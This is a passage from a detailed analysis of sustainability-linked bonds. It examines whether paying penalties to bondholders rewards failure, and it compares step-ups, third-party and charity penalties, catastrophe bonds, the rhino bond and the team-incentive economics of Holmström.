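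A moderate amount of insurance can be useful because an insured lender will bargain harder. The company then has less reason to pretend that it cannot pay, and lenders will finance more projects. But Bolton and Oehmke show that lenders buy too much insurance even at a fair price, because they do not bear the full loss when a deal falls through. They argue against taking away insured creditors' votes altogether, because that would also remove the benefit, and suggest that disclosing swap positions could help.

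The early evidence for empty creditors consisted mostly of allegations. Bolton and Oehmke mention the trucking company YRC, which restructured its debt only after a union threatened to protest outside the offices of hedge funds that were allegedly blocking the deal so that they could collect on their swaps. ISDA (2009), the trade body for the swaps market, pointed out that Hu and Black had acknowledged the evidence was slim.

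*Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Microdata*, a later and more persuasive study by Degryse, Gündüz and colleagues, examines a change in German bankruptcy law that effectively removed empty creditors' influence. After the change, companies with swaps traded on their debt became less likely to default, and the effect was larger where their creditors had hedged more. This suggests that a payment for failure can change what creditors do if the law also gives them the power to act.

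### Aurelius and Windstream

In 2015 Windstream, an American telecoms company, transferred its fibre and cable network to a new company and leased it back. According to *Court Rejects Windstream's Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million* (Schiller and Berro, 2019), the hedge fund Aurelius then bought Windstream bonds along with credit default swaps on its debt. In 2017 it served notice that the lease broke a promise in the bonds' terms, and directed the bondholders' trustee to sue.

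Windstream responded with a consent solicitation, offering fees and new notes to holders who would waive the alleged breach. The new notes would also dilute Aurelius's holding below the 25% it needed to pursue its claim. A majority of holders agreed. But in February 2019 a federal court ruled that the 2015 deal had broken the bonds' terms and that Windstream had not been entitled to issue the new notes. Holders therefore had no right to vote the new notes, and the waiver failed. The court awarded Aurelius $310.5 million plus interest.

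The ruling also put Windstream in default on other debts. The company filed for bankruptcy ten days later, even though it had no operational failures, according to JD Supra's *The Net Short*. BloombergQuint reported that Windstream's chief executive accused Aurelius of "predatory market manipulation" through the swaps.

Aurelius did not cause the breach. Windstream made the deal two years before Aurelius objected to it, and the court agreed that the bonds' terms prohibited it. Aurelius enforced a promise that most of the other holders were willing to waive, and the company went bankrupt as a result. How much Aurelius made on the swaps is less clear. Jones Day's *Windstream* (2019) explains that the committee that rules on swap payouts found no failure to pay. The later bankruptcy filing should have triggered payment, but swaps that had expired by then were unlikely to pay anything.

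An SLB holder is in a much weaker position than Aurelius was. The breach allowed Aurelius to demand early repayment, and the judgment then entitled other creditors to do the same on about $5.8 billion of loans and bonds. A missed sustainability target is not a default, as Latham & Watkins stresses, so holders cannot use it to force the company into bankruptcy. They can claim only the step-up or other penalty set out in the bond's terms.

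A step-up also pays much less than a credit default swap. If creditors recover 35% of their money after a default, a swap pays $65 for every $100 insured, about 47 times the $1.375 that General Mills's bondholders would have received. An investor can also insure more debt than they own, but they receive a step-up only on the bonds they hold.

Aurelius also needed only to persuade a court that something the company had already done was a breach. Bondholders who wanted a company to miss an emissions target would need it to emit more than it had promised, but they do not control its operations. The nearest equivalent to Aurelius would be an SLB holder who argued that the issuer had missed a target it claimed to have met.

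### Larger penalties and investors who want a miss

Larger penalties would narrow one of these differences. Bruno Caron, quoted by the law firm Miller Thomson, warned that a high enough penalty would attract investors who buy the bond cheaply before the rate rises and sell it at a profit afterwards. He said this "would defeat the purpose of these instruments".

Such trades do not make a miss more likely, but Caron's warning is more convincing if these investors buy enough bonds to decide a vote. With the General Mills step-up of 25 basis points, the $62.5 million holding in the earlier example would earn about $860,000 from a miss. A step-up of 100 basis points would raise that to about $3.4 million, which could pay for a serious campaign against a waiver.

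An investor could also come closer to being an empty creditor by betting against the issuer's ordinary bonds. If a miss damaged the company's credit, the profit on that bet would offset the fall in the SLB's price, and the investor would keep the step-up. According to Kramer Levin, lawyers added clauses to loans and high-yield bonds after Windstream to protect against "net-short" lenders, who gain more from a company's default than they lose. A similar clause in an SLB could deny such investors a vote on its targets.

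There appears to be no documented case of an SLB holder working to make an issuer miss its target, or blocking a waiver to keep a step-up. That is some reassurance about lawsuits and contested votes, which tend to leave a public record, but much less about investors who quietly stop pressing a company to improve. The record is also short. About 24 bonds faced target deadlines in 2024 and more than 250 in 2025, according to Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute figures in Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025). Because most penalties have been small, past behaviour is a poor guide to what holders would do if penalties were larger.

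### The holder as enforcer

Paying bondholders when the issuer misses its target gives them a reason to check whether it has. This is a strong argument for paying them, because the issuer otherwise has a great deal of control over whether a miss is found. It chooses the measure, calculates the result and hires the outside reviewer.

For example, Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition* announced in July 2026 that the company had met the greenhouse gas condition on a €750 million bond, with a result of 68% against a required 60%, so the interest rate stayed at 0.375%. An investor who would be paid more if the true figure were below 60% would have a reason to check how Tesco calculated it.

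ICMA notes that issuers may recalculate a target or baseline when an event has a material effect, for example a change of at least 5%. Someone then also has to check whether an acquisition really had that effect, and whether the new target is as demanding as the old one. A bondholder who would lose a step-up has a financial reason to check, and to claim the money if the answers are unsatisfactory.

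The risk of such a challenge may also discourage issuers from exaggerating their results, much as an insured lender in Bolton and Oehmke's model discourages a company from pretending that it cannot pay. The holder's motive matters less here than in a vote on a waiver. An investor who wants the issuer to miss its target can dispute an accurate figure, but the challenge should fail if the verification was sound.

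Bondholders can enforce only the bond's terms, so General Mills's investors would have had no claim merely because the company met its target largely by buying certificates. Checking also costs money, and every holder benefits from a successful challenge whether or not they helped pay for it. The $13,750 at stake for an investor with $1 million of the General Mills bond would not justify hiring a lawyer, though the $687,500 on a $50 million holding might. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* found that the legal documents for most of the SLBs it studied were public but spread across bond frameworks, press releases and websites, which makes checking slower.

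The investors most likely to challenge an issuer's figures are those with large holdings who bought because they expected a miss, and these are the investors critics worry about. Latham & Watkins warns that some funds with a sustainability mandate may have to sell after a miss, so they may no longer hold the bonds when there is a payment to claim. If the penalty went to a third party instead, bondholders would lose their financial reason to challenge the figures, and the third party would need the right and the means to do so.

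## Why a third party is needed if neither side is to gain from failure

Bondholders who receive the penalty have a reason to check the issuer's figures, but they also gain if it misses its target. As long as payments pass only between the issuer and its bondholders, any penalty for the issuer is a gain for them.

Suppose the issuer will pay its holders M in total if it misses the target and S otherwise. A miss then costs the issuer M − S, and the holders gain M − S. The holders profit from failure if M is larger than S, and the issuer profits if M is smaller. If M equals S, the target has no effect on payments and the bond is an ordinary bond.

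In the earlier equation L = H + T, L is the issuer's loss, H is the holders' gain and T is the third parties' gain. If the contract involves only the issuer and the holders, T is zero and the holders gain whatever the issuer loses. For the holders to gain nothing, a third party must receive all of L. Giving half to a charity only halves the holders' gain. If the holders are to lose money as well, the third party must receive more than the issuer pays.

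This argument covers only money that changes hands. A company that misses its target may also lose customers or its reputation, and those losses need not benefit anyone else. Bondholders may also lose from a wider spread or care about the target itself. When a third party receives the penalty, a miss therefore leaves bondholders worse off or indifferent, and they no longer have the step-up as a hedge.

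### Step-downs, catastrophe bonds and the rhino bond

The table shows how much money each party gains or loses if the borrower misses its target instead of meeting it, when $10 depends on the result.

| Structure | Borrower | Holders | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up | −$10 | +$10 | 0 |
| Step-down | −$10 | +$10 | 0 |
| Holders lose principal after a miss | +$10 | −$10 | 0 |
| Third-party penalty | −$10 | 0 | +$10 |
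| Donor pays holders for success | 0 | −$10 | +$10 |

Some issuers and investors have hoped that a step-down would avoid the embarrassment of a step-up. NatWest's *Step-downs* suggests that impact investors who dislike being seen to "profit" from a failed target could be early supporters. IFR's *Issuers push for carrot, not stick, in sustainability-linked bonds* quotes Anjuli Pandit of BNP Paribas on the appeal of step-downs to governments, which would have to pay for a step-up with taxpayers' money.

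A step-down bond still pays holders more after a miss than after a success, but it sells for less. Berrada and colleagues compare the two designs in an appendix to their pricing model. For example, a bond might repay $100, with an 80% chance that the issuer meets its target and no interest to discount. If the issuer owes an extra $10 after a miss, the fair price is $102. If the issuer instead pays $10 less after a success, the fair price is $92. Under either design, the holder gains $8 on the price paid after a miss and loses $2 after a success. The taxpayer in Pandit's example is no better off with a step-down either, because the government raises $10 less when it sells the bond.

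Investors resist step-downs mainly when they suspect the price will not fall far enough. NatWest reports a worry that issuers would get a "freebie" for meeting easy targets. Berlin Hyp, a German property lender, included a step-down in its bond framework but then issued a bond with an ordinary 25-basis-point step-up. It told IFR that investors and their computer systems were used to step-ups.

If bondholders had to pay the borrower when it missed its target, they would want it to succeed. Catastrophe bonds work this way. The sponsor, an insurer or government, sells the bond and keeps some or all of the investors' principal to cover its losses if a hurricane or other named disaster strikes. Medina and Wei (2026), in *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk*, put the value of outstanding catastrophe bonds at $65.5 billion in mid-2026.

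When a catastrophe bond pays out, the insurer that sponsored it gains whatever the investors lose. The insurer can influence the loss it reports, for example by settling claims generously, even though it cannot cause a hurricane. Suppose a $100 million bond pays out in full once the insurer's losses pass $1 billion. An insurer with losses of $999 million would be $98 million better off if it lost another $2 million. Medina and Wei propose that the bond pay out no faster than the loss grows. Between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, the insurer would receive one dollar for each extra dollar lost, so it would gain nothing from a higher figure.

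That solution works only if the sponsor has suffered a loss that the payout can match. A company that misses an emissions target has usually saved money by not cutting emissions. If it could also keep $10 of its bondholders' principal, the bond would reward it for a failure that, unlike a hurricane, is largely under its control.

The World Bank's "rhino bond" rewards investors for success without giving the borrower a reason to fail, because a donor funds the reward. The bank sold the five-year, $150 million bond in March 2022 to help protect black rhinos in two South African reserves. The World Bank's *Wildlife Conservation Bond Boosts South Africa's Efforts to Protect Black Rhinos* (2022) explains that investors receive no coupons, and the bank spends that money on conservation instead. At maturity, investors get their principal back plus a payment that depends on how fast the rhino population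 has grown. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, says that it funds this payment.

According to Norad, the Norwegian aid agency, the redirected coupons total about $9 million and the success payment is at most $13.76 million. Ignoring the timing of the payments, investors therefore end up somewhere between about $9 million worse off and about $4.8 million better off than if they had received the coupons. The World Bank's own costs do not depend on how the rhino population changes.

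The donor keeps up to $13.76 million if the rhino population fails to grow, so it is the party that gains financially from failure. This seems harmless because its purpose is to fund conservation, and it neither runs the reserves nor counts the rhinos. Conservation Alpha calculates the growth rate, and the Zoological Society of London verifies it. The World Bank's *South Africa* (2026) put growth at nearly 8% a year, about double the maximum target, so investors are on course for the full payment.

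Such a donor is hard to find, and the World Bank advises others who want to copy the design to secure one early. A fund may be willing to pay for more rhinos, but it has less reason to pay a profitable company's bondholders when the company cuts its own emissions.

### The penalty needed to make the issuer try

Changing the recipient does not weaken the issuer's incentive, provided that the issuer gives no weight to who gets the money. Berrada and colleagues model a company that can pay a cost f to improve its chance of meeting the target. Without the effort its chance is p₀, and with it the chance rises to p₁. If it misses, it owes a penalty G one period later. With an interest rate R, the company makes the effort when:

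G × (p₁ − p₀) / (1 + R) > f

Suppose the penalty is $10, effort raises the company's chance of meeting the target from 0.5 to 0.8, and there is no discounting. The company's expected penalty is $5 if it does not try and $2 if it does, so trying is worthwhile if it costs less than $3. The calculation is the same whether the $10 would go to bondholders, a charity or anyone else.

The price of the bond also does not affect whether the company makes the effort, because investors have already paid by the time it decides. They may have paid more because they expected the company to try, but the company keeps that money whether or not it does.

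Applied to a real bond, the condition shows that an ordinary step-up justifies little spending on meeting the target. Missing the target would have cost General Mills $6.875 million over the bond's life. In Feldhütter and colleagues' averages, extra effort cuts the chance of a miss from 39% to 14%, so the penalty would justify spending about $1.7 million on that effort. If the effort cost more than that, the company would need another reason to make it.

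Berrada and colleagues nevertheless find that, after companies issue SLBs, their emissions per dollar of revenue fall about seven percentage points a year faster than those of other companies. They take this as a sign that the typical penalty is large enough. With penalties this small, it seems at least as likely that companies already planning deep cuts chose to issue SLBs. The results for total emissions are weaker and mostly not statistically significant. Almost all the bonds in the sample had step-ups, so the study cannot show whether companies try harder when the penalty would go to someone other than the bondholders.

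### Who bears the expected penalty

The recipient does affect the bond's price, because investors pay more for a bond if they might receive the penalty themselves. The example below uses the same $10 penalty, a bond that repays $100 and an effort that costs $2.

| | Holders receive the penalty | A third party receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Price at issue | $102 | $100 |
| Repayment | −$100 | −$100 |
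| Expected penalty | −$2 | −$2 |
| Cost of effort | −$2 | −$2 |
| Issuer's expected result | −$2 | −$4 |
| Expected result if it does not try after selling the bond | −$3 | −$5 |

Trying leaves the issuer $1 better off than not trying in each column. Compared with the zero it would get from an ordinary bond and no effort, the issuer gives up $2 with a step-up and $4 with a third-party penalty. The third-party penalty costs more because the issuer bears it alone, whereas with a step-up, holders pay the issuer the expected penalty in advance and get it back on average.

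The size of this cost depends on whether investors pay for step-ups at all, which is unsettled. If they pay nothing, as Feldhütter and colleagues' estimate adjusted for easier trading implies, the issuer would get the same price for a bond whose penalty went to charity. If they pay a fair price, the cost is still modest at current penalties. With a 14% chance of a miss, the expected penalty on General Mills's $500 million bond would have been about $960,000 before discounting. A penalty ten times as large would raise the cost tenfold, unless it also made a miss less likely.

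### Investors who pay extra for the result

Some investors will accept a lower return to see the target met. Berrada and colleagues call the value these investors place on success d. If d is $10 and the effort raises the chance of success by 0.3, the investors will pay up to $3 more for the bond. Berrada and colleagues assume that the investors compete with one another until they pay the full $3.

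That extra $3 exceeds the $2 cost of the effort. With a step-up, the bond sells for $105 and the issuer ends up $1 better off than with an ordinary bond. Berrada and colleagues describe such a surplus as a transfer from the bondholders to the company's shareholders. If the penalty goes to a nonprofit instead, the bond sells for $103 and the issuer ends up $1 worse off than with an ordinary bond. Shareholders then profit only if investors' extra payment exceeds the expected penalty plus the cost of the effort, which in this example means that d must exceed $13.33 instead of $6.67.

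Berrada and colleagues therefore suggest directing some or all of the penalty to outsiders, such as charities, when bonds are overpriced. Shareholders would then keep less of what investors pay, but investors would not get a refund. In the example, investors spend $3 on a better chance of success whoever receives the penalty. The calculation leaves out any value they place on the charity's work, which might make them willing to pay more.

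If investors' extra payment for a sustainability-linked bond exceeds the cost of the effort to meet its target, every company profits from issuing one, including those that care nothing for the environment, so investors learn nothing about a company from its decision to issue. If the payment is less than that cost, only companies willing to lose money to show their commitment will issue one, so investors can tell them apart from the rest.

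A third-party penalty widens the range in which the signal works. When d is $10, a step-up bond is profitable for any company in the example, while a bond with a charity penalty costs the company $1. Investors can therefore learn something about a company that chooses the charity penalty, but only if they know roughly what the effort costs. Berrada and colleagues recommend that issuers disclose this cost in the bond's prospectus, which would also help investors judge a step-up bond.

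### Holmström's budget breaker

Economists found a similar need for an outside recipient in teams whose members share what they produce. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström concluded that when everyone can see the team's total output but nobody can see how hard each person worked, no way of dividing the whole output among the team can make all of them work as hard as they should.

An example with two workers, Ann and Ben, shows why a third party is needed. Each can add $50 to the team's output by working, at a personal cost of $30. If both work, they produce $100 at a total cost of $60. If only one works, output is $50, and nobody else can tell which of them shirked.

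Ann and Ben will each work only if shirking would cut their own pay by at least $30. Because a shortfall does not show who shirked, both must lose at least $30 whenever output falls to $50. Their combined pay must therefore drop by at least $60, but output has dropped by only $50. If they always share everything they produce, their pay cannot fall enough to deter both of them from shirking. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves the same point for any number of workers, each of whom can choose how hard to work.

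Holmström's solution was to let some of the output go to someone outside the team. Ann and Ben receive $50 each if they produce $100, and nothing if they produce less. Each now earns $20 after the cost of working and would lose all of it by shirking, so both work. If one of them did shirk, the remaining $50 would go to the outsider, whom economists call a budget breaker because the team's pay no longer has to equal its output.

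Ann and Ben could not achieve the same thing by promising to destroy the money, because after a shortfall both would rather split the $50 than destroy it. Both know this in advance, so the threat would not make them work. An outsider with a legal claim to the money has no reason to let them keep it.

A charity named to receive the penalty in a sustainability-linked bond (SLB) needs a claim that can't be waived without its consent. Bondholders who are owed a step-up want compensation for waiving it, but if the penalty is due to a charity, they lose no money by waiving it, and the issuer may win their votes with a small fee. Without such a claim, the issuer and the bondholders can cancel the penalty at the charity's expense.

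An SLB differs from Holmström's team because the company does most or all of the work. If only Ann's effort mattered, she could keep everything she produced, and no outsider would be needed. A step-up similarly makes the company pay for a miss, and giving that money to holders does no harm if they have no influence over the result. The argument for a third party is strongest when holders contribute, for example by pressing management to cut emissions faster or agreeing to correct a faulty target.

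Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that Holmström's result does not generally hold for workers who dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one after a bad result, can sometimes get full effort from such workers without any money leaving the team. The one member who is spared then profits from the others' punishment, which is the position that critics of step-ups want to avoid.

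### Bribing someone to fail

The outsider in Holmström's scheme gains from a shortfall. In *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) objected that the outsider may therefore try to cause one. They suggested that this risk helps explain why companies still pay for supervision when Holmström's scheme looks cheaper.

In the example, the outsider could secretly offer Ben $25 to shirk. Output would fall to $50 and the outsider would collect it.

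| | Both work | The outsider bribes Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | $20 | −$30 |
| Ben | $20 | $25 |
| Outsider | $0 | $25 |
| Total | $40 | $20 |

Ben gains $5 and the outsider $25. Ann has worked for nothing, and together the three have lost half the value the team could have created. The temptation is greater when workers can shirk by small amounts. As 鵜野 (2024) explains in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of the debate, the outsider would then pay for only a slight shortfall and collect almost the entire output. Hiring another outsider to receive the money does not help, because that person could offer the same bribe.

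Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied that the right payment scheme can remove the outsider's reason to cheat. As 鵜野 describes the reply, the workers can see total output, and because everyone should work under Holmström's scheme, a shortfall is evidence of a bribe. If the workers announce in advance that they will dismiss the outsider after any shortfall, the outsider has a reason not to arrange one.

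The threat of dismissal can deter the outsider from taking a bribe only if the job is worth keeping. In the example, the outsider earns nothing while the team succeeds, so dismissal would be no punishment. Paying the outsider $5 for each successful period would give them something to lose, but a $25 profit from one bribe would still equal five periods' pay.

The reply works poorly for a bond because the issuer may owe the penalty only once, and a charity that has already received the money loses little if the issuer drops it from later bonds. A missed target is also weak evidence of a bribe, so dismissing a recipient after a miss like Enel's could punish it for bad luck.

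### Paying the outsider to report a bribe

In *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström find a way to make the outsider useful even when secret deals are possible. They first show that the objection is correct for any contract that depends only on output. The outsider and Ben can make a side contract based on the same output figure and act as one person, so the outsider achieves nothing that the workers could not achieve alone.

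The proposed solution lets the outsider report a worker who has secretly accepted its bribe to shirk. Suppose the basic fine is $100, output falls short, and the outsider names Ben. Ben pays $200, Ann receives $100, and the outsider receives the other $100 plus the $50 of output. The outsider therefore gains by betraying Ben after he shirks. Ben foresees this and turns down the bribe.

A promise by the outsider not to report him would be unenforceable. Reports and fines under the original contract are private, so a judge enforcing the side contract could not tell whether the outsider had broken it.

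Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their contract needs large fines, which people with little money and companies with limited liability may be unable to pay. It also depends heavily on secrecy. Bull (2009), in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, shows that the outsider becomes useless again if the side contract can depend on the same reports as the original contract or on the payments that follow.

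Bull's assumptions are closer to how sustainability-linked bonds work. Issuers publish their results, and a penalty paid to a named charity would normally appear in the accounts of one side or the other, so anyone arranging a secret deal could easily check whether the money had moved. Choosing a recipient with little opportunity to make such a deal is therefore safer than relying on a contract that punishes secret deals.

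### What the recipient must not be able to do

A recipient who can return money to the company weakens the penalty even without an explicit bribe. In the earlier example, the $10 penalty made the effort worth $3 to the company, and the effort cost $2. If the recipient gives back 40% of the penalty, a miss costs the company only $6. The effort is then worth $1.80, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't make it.

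By not trying to meet the target, the company saves $2 but raises the expected penalty from $2 to $5. If the recipient promises a rebate worth between $1 and $3 on average, both are better off than if the company had tried. The penalty then only moves money between them, and their combined gain is the $2 the company didn't spend on meeting the target.

The money could return to the company indirectly. A foundation that the company controls could pay for projects the company had already planned, or a recipient could buy the company's products. If a recipient shared the penalty with bondholders, the bondholders would again gain from a missed target.

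A recipient that can influence the result is a danger even if it returns none of the money. An organisation that sets the target, measures performance or verifies the figures could turn a success into a miss and collect the penalty. So could one whose cooperation the company needs, such as a public body that decides whether the company may build a wind farm. The rhino bond avoids the measurement problem by giving the donor no part in counting the rhinos.

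A recipient without a formal role might still bribe someone who has one. Bribing the whole company would be expensive, because its owners bear the penalty and would want compensation for it. But an employee who compiles the emissions data, or a reviewer who checks them, may lose nothing if the company pays the penalty. Under the General Mills terms, $6.875 million is due after a miss, so a dishonest recipient could offer such a person a large sum and still keep most of the money.

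## Penalties paid to charities

Some sustainability-linked bonds, particularly those issued by Japanese companies, direct the penalty to a charity. An issuer that misses its target donates a small share of the bond's face value, and its bondholders collect the same interest as before. Whether the issuer loses anything depends on who picks the charity, whether the company would have given the money anyway, and who can enforce the donation.

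### How a donation clause works

In November 2021 the shopping-centre operator AEON Mall sold a five-year, ¥20 billion SLB with a target of running all its malls in Japan on carbon-free electricity by the end of the 2025 financial year. If it misses the target, it must give a public interest foundation a sum "equivalent to 0.2% of the bond issue amount" by the end of October 2026, according to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *Domestic Issuance List of Sustainability Linked Bond*. That is ¥40 million, or about $250,000 at mid-2024 exchange rates.

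Other Japanese clauses work in much the same way:

1. On a date fixed at issue, the issuer must show that it met the target. Nippon Thompson, which makes bearings, owes the money unless an outside reviewer has verified its success by 31 October 2028. The pump maker Ebara also treats a result that nobody can confirm as a miss, so it cannot escape the penalty by failing to measure.
2. The bond's terms set the sum as a percentage of the amount issued, most often 0.1%. If there are several targets, the issuer may divide the sum between them. The electronics company NEC puts seven-tenths on its emissions and three-tenths on keeping an "A" from CDP, an organisation that grades companies' climate disclosures.
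3. After a miss, the issuer chooses a recipient. Most clauses list only broad categories, such as public interest foundations, international organisations, certified non-profits and local governments.
4. The issuer usually pays before the bond matures, and then publishes the recipient and the amount, often with its reasons for the choice.

Sustainability-linked loans, like bonds, can require the borrower to make a donation if it misses its target. JA Mitsui Leasing, a finance company, has a framework for both in which one possible penalty is a donation set as a percentage of the amount raised. Each deal's documents specify the percentage. Bond investors can read those documents, but loan agreements are usually private, and ICMA notes that loan borrowers may report their results only to their lenders. Outsiders might therefore never learn that a borrower owed a donation.

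The 2020 edition of ICMA's principles requires an outside check on the target but does not require anyone to confirm that a charity received the penalty payment.

### What issuers have promised

The table gives some of the terms in the ministry's list, with the sums in yen worked out from the percentages.

| Issuer and date | Bond | Owed after a miss | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyu Fudosan, October 2021 | ¥10 billion, 10 years | 0.25% for each of two targets (up to ¥50 million) | Groups linked to a "Green Linkage Project", or similar ones |
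| AEON Mall, November 2021 | ¥20 billion, 5 years | 0.2% (¥40 million) | A foundation, such as the AEON Environmental Foundation |
| TDK, December 2021 | ¥40 billion, 7 years | 0.3% (¥120 million), if it misses at least two of three targets | Conservation bodies |
| Obayashi, April 2022 | ¥20 billion, 5 years | 0.07% and 0.03% for two targets (up to ¥20 million) | Conservation bodies |
| Shiga Prefecture, May 2022 | ¥5 billion, 10 years | 0.1% (¥5 million) | A climate fund that the prefecture set up |
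| Orient, July 2023 | ¥20 billion, 3 years | 0.1% (¥20 million) | A body working in South-East Asian countries where Orient operates |

These sums are small even for SLBs. A single payment of 0.1%, or ¥20 million on a ¥20 billion bond, equals a 25-basis-point step-up that lasts less than five months. If extra effort cut the chance of a miss from 39% to 14%, as in Feldhütter and colleagues' averages, avoiding the penalty would justify spending only ¥5 million on that effort. TDK owes nothing if it misses one of its three targets.

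Penalties paid to bondholders can be about as small, so the choice of a charity doesn't seem to explain the low amounts. If Kao, a Japanese consumer goods company, misses its 2026 emissions target, the interest rate on its bond maturing in 2028 rises by only 10 basis points. Over the year or so left before the bond matures, this would cost Kao about as much as a typical donation.

Researchers have probably undercounted the early donation bonds. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) examined 208 SLBs issued up to the end of 2021 and found only three whose sole type of penalty was a donation. The ministry lists four from the last three months of 2021 alone: the three in the table and one from Arakawa Chemical.

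Very little is known about what happens after a miss. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that, according to Yasunobu Katsuki of Mizuho Securities, most Japanese issuers had yet to assess their targets in June 2024. Several assessment dates have passed since then. NEC was due to determine by the end of July 2026 whether it had met the targets on a ¥60 billion bond, and AEON Mall planned to report its result around September. The Ministry of the Environment's list gives the terms of each bond but not the outcomes. Being listed does not amount to official approval. *Issuance of Sustainability-Linked Bonds in Japan* (2024) warns that the ministry does not screen the bonds and relies on the labels that issuers and financial institutions declare.

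### What investors will accept

Researchers can use donation bonds to test whether investors value the sustainability label itself. An investor might pay more for a step-up bond because of the possible extra interest, but a donation bond's penalty goes to charity. If a donation bond yields less than an ordinary bond from the same company, investors are giving up income for some other reason.

Feldhütter and colleagues found 24 usable bonds, from 18 companies, that each promised a donation or a purchase of carbon offsets. They compared each one with the same company's ordinary bonds, as they had done for step-ups. Across about 4,500 daily observations, the donation and offset bonds yielded 1.89 basis points less on average.

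Donation bonds can come close to the "free lunch" that Kölbel and Lambillon described for step-ups, because the donation can be about as small as the saving from a lower yield. On a five-year, ¥20 billion bond, a yield 1.89 basis points lower saves the issuer about ¥19 million over the bond's life, while a donation of 0.1% costs ¥20 million. An issuer that sold the bond at that lower yield and missed its target would roughly break even after donating, before paying for outside reviews. If it met the target, it would keep the whole saving.

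Easier trading may account for some of the 1.89-point difference, as it may for the price premium on step-up bonds. The sample also mixes donations with offsets, and the researchers give no separate figure for donations. Ajinomoto and Asics, which are among the largest issuers in the sample, both promise to buy emission credits, according to the ministry's list.

Most of the largest issuers of these bonds are Japanese, and their average credit rating is about A−, nearly two notches above that of companies whose bonds pay holders after a miss. Feldhütter and colleagues estimate that the yield advantage shrinks by 1.62 basis points for each notch a rating falls. Other things being equal, it would disappear for a company rated BBB+, a little below the average.

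The result shows that investors will buy an SLB that can never pay them extra, without demanding a noticeably higher yield. They may want a bond with a sustainability label whatever the penalty, so the result does not show that they care about the donation. The study also does not test whether these issuers tried any harder to meet their targets.

### Why issuers chose donations

Issuers often gave the researchers two reasons for paying penalties to charities. They were concerned that a step-up rewards investors for the company's failure, and they also had an accounting reason unrelated to incentives.

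A penalty paid to charity leaves the bondholder's payments unchanged, which avoids an accounting problem that a higher coupon may cause. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, an investor who holds a bond to collect its payments can usually record it at amortised cost, which is roughly the price paid, adjusted gradually towards face value. To qualify, the bond must pay only principal and interest, where interest compensates the lender for time, credit risk and the ordinary costs of lending. A coupon that rises when a company emits too much carbon may fail this test. The investor must then record the bond at market value, so every change in its price affects reported profits.

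This reason is weaker since the International Accounting Standards Board amended IFRS 9 in May 2024, with effect from 2026. A coupon linked to an emissions target can now pass the test if its payments do not differ significantly from those on an identical bond without the link. Many 25-basis-point step-ups should qualify.

Feldhütter and colleagues do not report how many issuers gave each reason or which reason mattered more. A company may have chosen a donation to suit its investors' accounting, without worrying about their incentives. The popularity of donation clauses in Japan is therefore weak evidence that issuers there accept the criticism of step-ups.

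### Investors who promise to give the money away

Bondholders could instead collect the step-up and donate it. Some investors have pledged to do so, according to A&O Shearman's *Enhanced terms can increase appetite for sustainability-linked bonds* (2022), which does not name them. The law firm would rather write donations or offset payments into the bond's terms than leave them up to each investor.

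An investor who keeps the pledge no longer profits from a miss. In the earlier example of a bond on the General Mills terms with a 30% chance of a miss, the investor pays about $0.41 per $100 for the possible step-up. If the company misses its target, the investor receives $1.375 and gives it away, so they lose the $0.41 whether or not the company meets its target. With a donation clause, the bond's price would not have included the $0.41.

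An investor's pledge to donate the extra interest from a missed target covers only that investor. Other holders keep their extra interest, and so does anyone who later buys the pledged bonds. The investor can also profit without receiving any extra interest, by selling the bond once a miss looks more likely and its price has risen, and the pledge would not cover that gain. Fund managers also need authority to donate the extra interest, because it belongs to their clients.

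Pledges have two advantages over donation clauses. Under a pledge, the issuer owes the money to its bondholders, who know about the debt and have a clear right to collect it. The investor also chooses the charity, so the issuer cannot direct the money to a cause it prefers.

### What the issuer may get back

A donation may cost the issuer less than its face value after tax. If a company pays tax at 30% and can deduct a ¥20 million gift, the gift costs it ¥14 million. But companies can usually deduct interest too, so a ¥20 million interest step-up would cost the same. Tax relief makes a donation a weaker penalty than an equal step-up only where the tax rules treat gifts more generously than interest. Many countries limit the deduction for gifts, which would make the donation the harsher penalty.

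A company that already gives to charity has an easier way to reduce the cost. Suppose it donates ¥100 million a year to environmental groups and owes a ¥20 million penalty for missing its target. It can label ¥20 million of its usual giving as the penalty and spend nothing extra, so L in the earlier equation is zero. Charities as a whole then receive no more than they would have without the penalty.

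ICMA tries to prevent this by describing acceptable donations as ones "to pre-determined beneficiaries beyond a business-as-usual budget". It also expects issuers and investors to have trouble agreeing on an appropriate donation unless it is clearly linked to the target. Most of the Japanese clauses, at least as the Ministry of the Environment summarises them, neither name a beneficiary nor require the company to maintain its other giving. Fuyo General Lease says it will mainly consider organisations whose work fits its existing social contribution policy, which are the ones it would be most likely to support anyway.

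The recipient may also be close to the issuer. AEON Mall and its parent company, AEON, have both named the AEON Environmental Foundation as a possible recipient. The two companies could owe up to ¥220 million in penalties under four bonds that mention the foundation. The foundation may spend all the money on conservation, but if the companies would have supported it anyway, they could cut their usual contribution by the amount of the penalty.

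If Shiga Prefecture misses its target, it must make an additional contribution to a fund that it set up to pay for cutting greenhouse gases. If the contribution did not have to be additional, the prefecture could count money it had already budgeted. Even an additional payment would go towards the prefecture's own climate goals, which may be a sensible use of public money but is hardly a payment to an outsider.

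Arakawa Chemical, which makes products from pine resin, promised to donate to groups that plant pine trees if it missed its emissions target. If it missed its target for sales of sustainable products, it would fund education for students and children, with the stated aim of improving "product development capabilities". Both causes are related to the company's business, though the sums are too small to secure its supply of resin or chemists. Even so, issuers that can design their own penalties will tend to choose ones they don't much mind paying.

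Good publicity may offset more of the cost. A company that pays its penalty to a charity can announce a gift alongside the missed target, which it can't do with an interest rate step-up. It would get less credit for generosity if it had to call the payment a penalty and name the missed target in the same notice.

### Who can make the issuer pay
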